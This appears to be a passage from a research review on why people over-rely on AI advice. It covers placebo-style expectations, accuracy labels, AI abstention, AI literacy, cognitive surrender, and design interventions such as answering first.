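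In one round, the students knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed AI was predicting and smoothing their movements. In the third, they rested a hand on a fake sensor and believed AI was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and sweating. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the deception convincing, and no student suspected it.

| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
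|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |

Only the difference in expectations was statistically significant. With 28 participants, the study could have missed small effects on performance or workload, but the expected improvement did not appear. In interviews, students still described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster.

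*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar pattern with word puzzles. In its second experiment, people unscrambled 40 words without help and another 40 while believing that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty. There was no AI and the difficulty did not change. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their forecasts were more accurate with the AI only because their faith in it happened to offset their tendency to underestimate themselves. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher in the round they believed used AI.

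A bad description does not always lower expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some people that an AI system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. They told others that it was reliable and improved performance. Participants identified letters that flashed briefly on a screen, but there was no AI.

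People expected to do better with the system than without it, whichever description they had heard. Their forecasts beforehand and estimates afterwards put their average score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. They did perform very slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. But only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the effect was no different for those who had doubted it, which makes it less certain that belief was the cause.

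Part of this optimism came from careless reading, so a warning may fail because people haven't taken it in. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to another 90 people and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. People who didn't have to pass this check expected to get about 20 more answers out of 200 right with the AI, while those who did expected fewer than 3 more but still thought the AI would make them faster.

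None of these experiments included AI output to accept or reject, so they tested beliefs but not overriding. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' 2023 work also concerns beliefs. According to Morabito and colleagues, the 2023 work found that what people hear about an AI beforehand changes how trustworthy they think it is.

In an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, summarised by von Felten and colleagues, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. This is a reason to doubt that hype will automatically make people override a system less, even if it raises their opinion of it.

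### Does it help to state the AI's accuracy?

A specific accuracy figure seems to influence behaviour more than a good reputation does. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When people were told how accurate the advice was, they used all three sources more, and they used the more accurate ones most.

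The figures therefore changed how much people followed the advice, which the general expectation had not. They also helped people choose between better and worse advisers, which is different from telling a single adviser's right answers from its wrong ones.

People may respond more to the presence of a figure than to its size, perhaps because any percentage makes a system look tested. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Claiming that the machine was 87% accurate raised their trust in its predictions compared with giving no figure, and claiming 50% raised it only slightly less. A machine that is right half the time when choosing between "deceptive" and "genuine" is no better than a coin toss, so people should have ignored its predictions.

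*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found a weaker effect. Showing people an accuracy statement alongside guidelines did not significantly increase their trust in the machine. They trusted its correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but this doesn't show that the accuracy statement helped.

Yin and colleagues showed in 2019 that people's trust in a system is affected by both the accuracy they are told about and the accuracy they observe as it works, as Morabito and colleagues note. People told that a system is highly accurate may therefore still lose trust in it after seeing a few errors, given how sharply confidence fell in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

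Even a well-deserved reputation can lead people to rely too much on an AI's answers when they are wrong. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers (systems that sort items into categories) with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. It measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. By this measure, people trusted the most accurate classifiers most, so those classifiers' mistakes were the most persuasive. This over-reliance may be acceptable, since someone who defers to a 97% accurate system will seldom be misled.

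Knowing a system's true accuracy helps people decide whether to defer to it in general, but not which of its answers to reject.

### A "learning" label

In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacón, Kausel and colleagues (2025) added a "learning" label to algorithms to emphasise that their predictions become more precise over time. This might reassure people who think a machine's errors are permanent. In five studies, 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions with money at stake.

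People used algorithms with the label more than algorithms without it. Once the accuracy of the advice rose beyond a certain threshold, they also increased their use of the labelled algorithms more than their use of the others.

The label therefore increased adherence, and it may have made people more willing to update their view of a system as it improved. That would be useful with AI, since a system's accuracy last year can be a poor guide to its accuracy now. But people can notice that a system has improved overall without noticing which of its answers are wrong. And if the algorithm didn't improve, the label would be hype and the extra adherence would be unjustified.

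### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A system can also give people a sense of its limits by declining some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants in the analysis made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or dealing with debt. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

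One group received advice on all eight questions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful, and on two questions in the middle, the AI displayed "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
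|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to answer some questions, people who rated themselves as experts became more willing to accept its advice later. Acceptance among everyone else fell, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The effect depended on how good people thought they were. When Wolczynski and colleagues grouped people by the accuracy of their first answers instead, they found no such difference.

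The self-rated experts' reported confidence in the AI's recommendations did not detectably rise relative to everyone else's, so a higher opinion of the AI does not seem to explain why they accepted more of them. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly weighing advice against one's own judgement is tiring, and that confident people got a rest when the AI declined to give any. These people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the statistical analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which their acceptance rose, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

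Among self-rated experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% during the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes declined. Declining may therefore have done more to keep acceptance from falling than to raise it.

On two of the middle questions, the AI that always gave advice recommended a different option even to people who had already chosen well. This complicates the comparison because it could have annoyed confident people. Wolczynski and colleagues tested for this and found no sign that self-rated experts who faced more disagreement accepted less advice later.

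The experiment could not test whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the AI never gave bad advice. Each question had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Accepting its advice either improved a poor answer or swapped one good answer for another, so following it more often could raise a person's score but not lower it. When the AI sometimes declined, the self-rated experts finished with more right answers relative to everyone else, but the same willingness to follow advice would have hurt them if some of it had been wrong.

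The AI also declined questions at random, so users could infer nothing from a refusal. Systems outside the laboratory would ideally decline when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI would get 75 out of 100 questions right, but declines 20 of them, including 15 that it would have got wrong. It then gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 87.5%. Users have fewer mistakes to catch and more reason to accept its answers. But the system did not identify the 10 remaining mistakes as doubtful, and users who trust it because it declines some questions may be less likely to check them.

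## Do people who know more about AI override it better?

People who understand how AI systems work should be harder to impress with an advertisement, and they may know which answers to doubt. For instance, someone who has learned that chatbots invent references can check an answer's references before using it. Research results depend on how knowledge of AI is measured. Some researchers set a test, some ask people to rate their own knowledge, and others ask about people's experience with AI. People who do well on tests reject more bad advice, but they also reject more good advice. People who rate their own knowledge highly tend to be more confident without making better decisions.

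### Programmers and invented data

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, 2025) studied how AI literacy affects programmers' use of good and bad AI advice. AI literacy means knowing how AI works, where it fails and how to judge its output. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* accepted the plan for the experiment in January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports* page. The researchers had not yet collected their data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

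The plan published with *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026) was to recruit Americans online who said they could program. They would take an AI literacy test that Weber and colleagues designed to measure knowledge objectively, rather than relying on how much people thought they knew. They would then do three short Python programming tasks. For each, they would write their own code, see code from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and then have a chance to revise their own. Afterwards they would learn how many of five hidden checks each version had passed.

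Copilot's code was good on the first and third tasks. On the second, one group got good code and the other got code that failed the checks. In one example, participants had to delete rows with gaps in the relevant columns from a table of job adverts. The bad code used columns for location, industry and sector, which the table did not have. Copilot can make this mistake when it has access to a programmer's code but not the data, because it fills in the most likely column names. Participants had a picture of the data, so they could catch the mistake by comparing the column names in the code with those in the picture.

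Leffrang and colleagues expected AI-literate programmers to reject more of the bad code and then to regain trust in Copilot faster. Someone who realises that Copilot failed because it lacked the table has less reason to distrust its next suggestion than someone who thinks it is a bad system. Psychologists call it "correspondence bias" when people blame an adviser's character or ability for a failure that the circumstances explain.

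In "Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?", Leffrang and colleagues found that programmers with higher AI literacy took less of Copilot's advice, especially when it was bad. But these programmers also took less of its good advice, and the researchers describe the mistrust that goes with literacy as both beneficial and detrimental.

The only figures here come second-hand from OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a summary by a company that sells AI services. It reports that the 542 programmers took 5.6% less advice when the advice was bad, and that each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with taking 3.5% less. If these figures are right, a programmer one standard deviation above average in AI literacy took about 7% less advice than one a standard deviation below. That is larger than the 5.6% difference between good and bad advice, which suggests that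 most participants were not good at spotting bad code.

Rejecting more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong, improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose AI-literate people rejected an extra 10 percentage points of an AI's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions and an extra 4 points of its right ones. They would be more accurate than less literate people only if the AI were right less than about 71% of the time.

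The measure of advice-taking is also rough. Weight on advice normally measures how far someone moved towards the advice. For code, the plan instead divides how much a person changed their first version by how much Copilot's version differs from that first version. Someone who fixed their own code without borrowing anything from Copilot would therefore appear to have taken its advice.

### Does AI appeal more to people who know less?

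Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They used cross-country data and six further studies, and their finding contradicts what people expected in four surveys. Literacy here means objective knowledge, and receptivity means interest in having AI do tasks, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*.

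Tully and colleagues argue that the link exists because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and that these people feel awe when it does something that appears to need uniquely human qualities. They found that the link changed for tasks that don't seem to need those qualities, which fits this explanation. They also found that beliefs about AI's capability, its ethics or its effect on humanity did not explain the link.

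So people can be enthusiastic about an AI without believing it is especially accurate. Receptivity also differs from over-reliance. Someone who is delighted to have AI write a wedding speech may still check every name in it, while someone who has avoided AI for years may accept a wrong answer it gives about a tax form.

Receptivity could still affect how many mistakes people accept. If people who know little about AI use it for more tasks, they may accept more wrong answers in total even if they catch the same share of errors as everyone else. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) also warns that emphasising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it. Such overestimation would connect receptivity to over-reliance more directly, but a study of people's interest in using AI does not test that link.

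### A little knowledge compared with none

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. People who know a little would therefore show the most automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking.

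They tested this on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

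Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of people's background in AI:

- **Tested knowledge** (one-fifth of the index) came from two quiz questions, which were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both completely right.
- **Familiarity** (two-fifths) meant having heard or read about AI, for example from friends or in the news.
- **Experience** (two-fifths) meant having done some programming, and having used a particular application and recognised it as AI.

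They then estimated how often people would change their answer after advice from the AI:

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All three measures show the predicted arch. The rise is steepest for familiarity, which requires little more than having heard of AI, and four-fifths of the index measures exposure to AI rather than tested understanding. This may help explain why people at the bottom of this index were less willing to take an AI's advice, while Tully and colleagues found that people who know less are more receptive.

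The fall in switching at higher levels of background is less certain than the rise at lower levels. The published coefficients imply that the 16% for the combined index applies to someone who scores 1, but the highest score in the paper's summary statistics is 0.86. At that score, the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The formula also puts the peak at about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background would go with more switching. The raw rates peak earlier, at around the average score of 0.23, so the data don't settle how much knowledge counts as "a little".

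More switching also doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias. The curve counts every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each recommendation would be correct, so if both outcomes were equally likely, the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants did little better, getting 53% of the practice rounds right. When both are that inaccurate, believing one over the other makes little difference to accuracy. The people who switched most were therefore more willing to defer to the AI without necessarily making more mistakes.

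### People who rate their own knowledge highly

Many researchers measure people's knowledge of AI by asking them how much they know, but these self-ratings may not match test results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a paper by Zhang and colleagues whose title refers to a "misalignment between self-reported and objective-based measures" of AI literacy.

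Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, used self-ratings. They gave 246 people in the US 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test, and everyone had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right, about 3.5 more than people in an earlier study who had no AI. They thought they had got 16.5 right on average, about 3.5 too many, and nobody actually got more than 16. The abstract rounds the gain to three points and the overestimate to four.

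Participants overrated ChatGPT even more. Afterwards, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems alone, but it averaged only 13.7 over 100 runs. That was still slightly better than the participants' average, so as a group they would have done no worse by copying its answers.

At the end, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-question scale covering three areas. The table shows how these ratings correlated with other results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

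| Self-rated literacy | Overestimation of own score | Average confidence | Actual score | Telling own right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores more, by roughly 0.8 of a problem for each standard deviation of self-rated understanding. The effect is small, and the other two areas had no statistically significant link to overestimation. The correlations in the last two columns matter more for overriding, but none can be distinguished from zero. People who rated their literacy highly were more confident, but they did not solve more problems and were no better at knowing which of their answers were right.

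Most participants were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were typically more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.4, close to that of the used-car shoppers, but it measures people's confidence in their own final answers, not their ability to judge the AI's answers. The overall pattern was the same in a second study, where 452 people could earn money by judging their own performance accurately.

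The link between technical understanding and overestimation may reflect how people rate themselves more than what they know. People who overrate their abilities will tend to rate themselves highly on both AI literacy and logic. Participants also rated their literacy after the task, when those who thought they had done well may have felt more expert. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That may be true, but self-ratings can't show what people with real technical knowledge would do.

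Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, found a much larger difference in behaviour. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians saw recommendations supposedly from machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, but the researchers had made them up so that two out of three matched an expert panel's choices.

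Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. These figures combine right and wrong recommendations, but the extra overrides do not seem to have been good ones. Clinicians who claimed more familiarity tended to choose worse drugs (a correlation of −0.19) and to be more confident in their choices (0.13). Always accepting the recommendation would have scored 0.67 on the experts' scale from 0 to 1, while the clinicians averaged 0.36, with or without recommendations.

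The 5% figure is suspiciously low. The experts rated 24 drugs, so someone picking one of them at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. A competent psychiatrist who ignored the recommendations should match them more often than that, because most of the recommendations were good. Clinicians who claimed more familiarity also tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful (0.32), although they seldom followed them. Some respondents may have ticked the top of every scale and chosen drugs carelessly, which is a risk when an online survey recruits through social media and pays with a gift card.

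### Who learns about AI?

None of these researchers controlled who knew about AI, so people who know more may override differently for some other reason.

People who know more about AI may override it better because they are more skilled at the task. They may be better programmers, for example, and a better programmer has more reason to override Copilot. Suppose skilled programmers catch 60% of bad suggestions and unskilled ones catch 30%, regardless of what they know about AI. If 70% of AI-literate programmers are skilled and only 30% of the others are, the AI-literate group will catch 51% of bad suggestions and the others 39%. Knowledge of AI would appear to help even though it had no effect.

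Leffrang and colleagues planned to adjust for this by measuring how well each person's first code worked and asking about their programming experience. They also planned to adjust for trust in AI, but doing so could hide part of the effect of AI literacy. If knowing more about AI makes people less trusting, and less trusting people reject more bad code, then comparing only people with equal trust removes that part of the effect.

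Skill may also explain the clinicians' results. Those who claimed more familiarity with machine learning may have been worse at choosing antidepressants, in which case they would have chosen poorly even without advice. Or they may have overrated themselves in general, which would lead them both to claim more knowledge of machine learning and to prefer their own choice of drug.

Opinions of AI can also come before knowledge of it. People who like AI may read more about it, which would link knowledge to trust. People who have lost work to an AI's mistake may also read about AI to find out what went wrong, which would link knowledge to distrust. A survey that measures opinions and knowledge at the same time can't show which came first.

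Comparisons between whole groups have the same problem. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) reports that a group from the US Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and was less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making, including training specific to AI, can reduce this bias. But the academy selects its students and teaches them much besides AI. To isolate the effect of AI knowledge, researchers would have to teach randomly chosen participants about AI and compare their overrides with those of the other participants.

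## Why do people accept wrong answers they could have caught?

People who know that an AI makes mistakes may still accept one they could have caught with a moment's thought. Some may believe the AI is right, while others may have doubts but find checking too much work. Teaching people how an AI fails could correct the mistaken belief, but it will do little for those who already have doubts and don't act on them.

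Some errors are too hard for the person to catch, so over-reliance doesn't always mean carelessness. The best evidence that people accept errors they could have caught comes from experiments in which some participants work without the AI. If people with a faulty AI do worse than people working alone, some of them must have accepted mistakes they could have avoided.

### Trusting the AI over one's own assessment

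*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) tested whether people follow AI advice too readily in an uncertain situation. Merely knowing that the advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Participants had money at stake, and following the advice often left them and others worse off.

These people apparently followed the AI because they thought it knew better, though some may have wanted something to blame if the choice went badly. The effort of checking is a poor explanation, because they had already formed a view and acting on it would have taken no more work than following the AI.

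*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked people's trust in an AI from one decision to the next. In the first experiment, 60 laypeople answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

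When people disagreed with the AI, their last trust rating predicted whether they switched to its answer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. These figures are high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the questionnaire study described earlier, found a much weaker link.

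Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, when they trusted it more. Trust may not be the cause, because nobody assigned these trust levels at random. For example, a doctor who finds a case hard has good reason both to trust the AI and to switch to its answer.

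In a later experiment on the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The wait gave people no new information, so some of them must have been able to catch the AI's mistakes but answered too quickly. Showing highly trusting people reasons why the AI might be wrong also reduced over-reliance, and worked better than always showing such reasons to everyone.

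### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but a few seconds of checking shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

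In the first experiment, 359 people each worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

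People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates how careless people were, because many would have got those puzzles wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people were most likely to come up with on their own, so some may have taken it as confirmation, but the experiment didn't record what they thought before they asked.

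When the chatbot was wrong, people who had access to it were 14 percentage points less accurate than people who had no chatbot, so they missed about three in ten of the puzzles they would have solved alone. If accuracy fell only when people consulted the chatbot, it fell by about 27 points in those cases. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

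Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust, which would raise an 80% chance to 93%. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how much they had just used the chatbot.

People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles it got wrong. When they did consult it, they weren't detectably better than others at resisting its wrong answers. They may have done better mainly because they worked out more of the puzzles themselves.

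### Time pressure, payment and feedback

A deadline did not make people follow a chatbot more in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, though it should have if they followed it to save effort. Of the 485 people with access to the chatbot, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people with a deadline consulted the chatbot no more often than the others (50% of the time, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%).

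The deadline mainly affected what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. Across all the experiments combined, people under time pressure replaced the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one 6% of the time, compared with about 18% without time pressure. They replaced it with another wrong answer about 14% of the time, up from about 6%. Running out of time counted as a mistake, which may account for part of the change.

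In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and slightly fewer of its right answers (8% compared with 12%). Calculated from those rates, d-prime, a measure of how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, was about 1.2 for this group and 0.3 for the control group. They were much better at spotting wrong answers, not just more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

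It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because payment and feedback were introduced together. Payment gives people more reason to check, and feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Feedback can also teach them to expect a trick in the next puzzle. Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% when people worked without the chatbot, so people were not merely becoming more wary of AI.

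With payment and feedback, people caught more of the chatbot's mistakes, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by 19 points compared with what their group achieved without it. The equivalent loss in the control group was 12 points. The difference between those losses could easily be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the loss smaller.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

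*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of them right.

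In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" or left the question blank 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. In that experiment, the rate was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while saying "I don't know" cost nothing. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI in Studies 2 and 3, but its answer appeared automatically in Study 4.

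| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right answers, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right answers, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Right answers, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports these changes and a drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but no single experiment produced all of them. The 44% is the highest starting rate in any of the five experiments.

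With access to the AI, people guessed wrong on some questions where they would otherwise have said they didn't know. They also gave fewer right answers, so some must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Payment helped a little. In Studies 3 and 4, it raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with the AI by about 6 percentage points. People who could choose whether to consult the AI also did so less often when paid, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Payment still improved accuracy in Study 4, where everyone had to see the AI's answer. Some people evidently had a better answer of their own and were more likely to use it when money was at stake.

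People lost much more money on the paid task with the AI than without it. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, paid people without the AI answered 27% of questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, losing an average of about 3 cents over six questions. With the AI, they answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing about 36 cents.

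Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the AI was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know, and participants had little reason to suspect that this AI was so bad at film details. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other questions might reasonably take its word. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right, and with such an AI, fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement.

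### When checking is worth the effort

Louise David and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people often accept an AI's wrong answers because they weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, though they may do so without noticing.

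Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a correct answer earns you 50 cents, and checking always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer earns 40 cents on average. Checking earns the full 50, so it is worth doing if the effort bothers you less than losing 10 cents would. In general, you should check when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the mistake × value of being right > cost of checking

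Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and checking its answer takes effort you value at 3 cents. Checking gains you 10 cents on average when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it earns 1 cent, so it is worthwhile only for the larger reward. If you believed the same AI was right 95% of the time, you would expect checking to gain only 2.5 cents even for the 50-cent reward, and you wouldn't check. Overestimating an AI can therefore make people skip a check that they would otherwise think worthwhile.

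Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

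| Change | Effect on accepting wrong exits |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of an easy one, no route shown | More |
| Highlighted route added, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added, hard maze | Less |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted route, medium or hard maze | More |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Less |

The highlighted route helped in the hard maze, where following it was much easier than searching for the exit. In an easy maze, people could find the exit quickly without it. Written directions were so tedious to follow that they worked no better than showing no route. This may explain why AI explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's argument about a law-school admission test question can take about as much effort as answering the question.

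One version made mistakes very easy to spot by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But real AI explanations seldom highlight mistakes this way, and an AI that could reliably flag its mistakes could presumably correct them.

A further experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an easier version of the task. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions. That difference is only about 2 cents per maze, so even a small saving in effort can matter when a right answer is worth little.

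To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers called the AI's answers "suggestions", didn't state its accuracy and gave no feedback during the main task. But a harder maze may also make people doubt their own ability, giving them another reason to accept the AI's exit. The payment result is easier to interpret because a larger bonus doesn't change the AI's accuracy or the maze's difficulty.

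### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Making people think before they can see the AI's answer can change this calculation. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw recommends that when people want to protect their skills or critical thinking, they form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation or making them wait for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. That result is for the designs combined, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

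Designs that force people to think have drawbacks. Participants liked them less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, although they may need the help least. Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, note that people also relied less on the AI when it was right. Part of the drop in over-reliance may therefore come from a general reluctance to follow the AI rather than a better ability to tell when it is wrong.

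People also sometimes abandon a good answer that they reached before seeing the AI's. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment made their own diagnosis first, yet accepted a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. They had already done much of the thinking, so reluctance to think about the case is a weaker explanation for their mistakes. But they may still have been unwilling to recheck the symptoms to work out which diagnosis was right.

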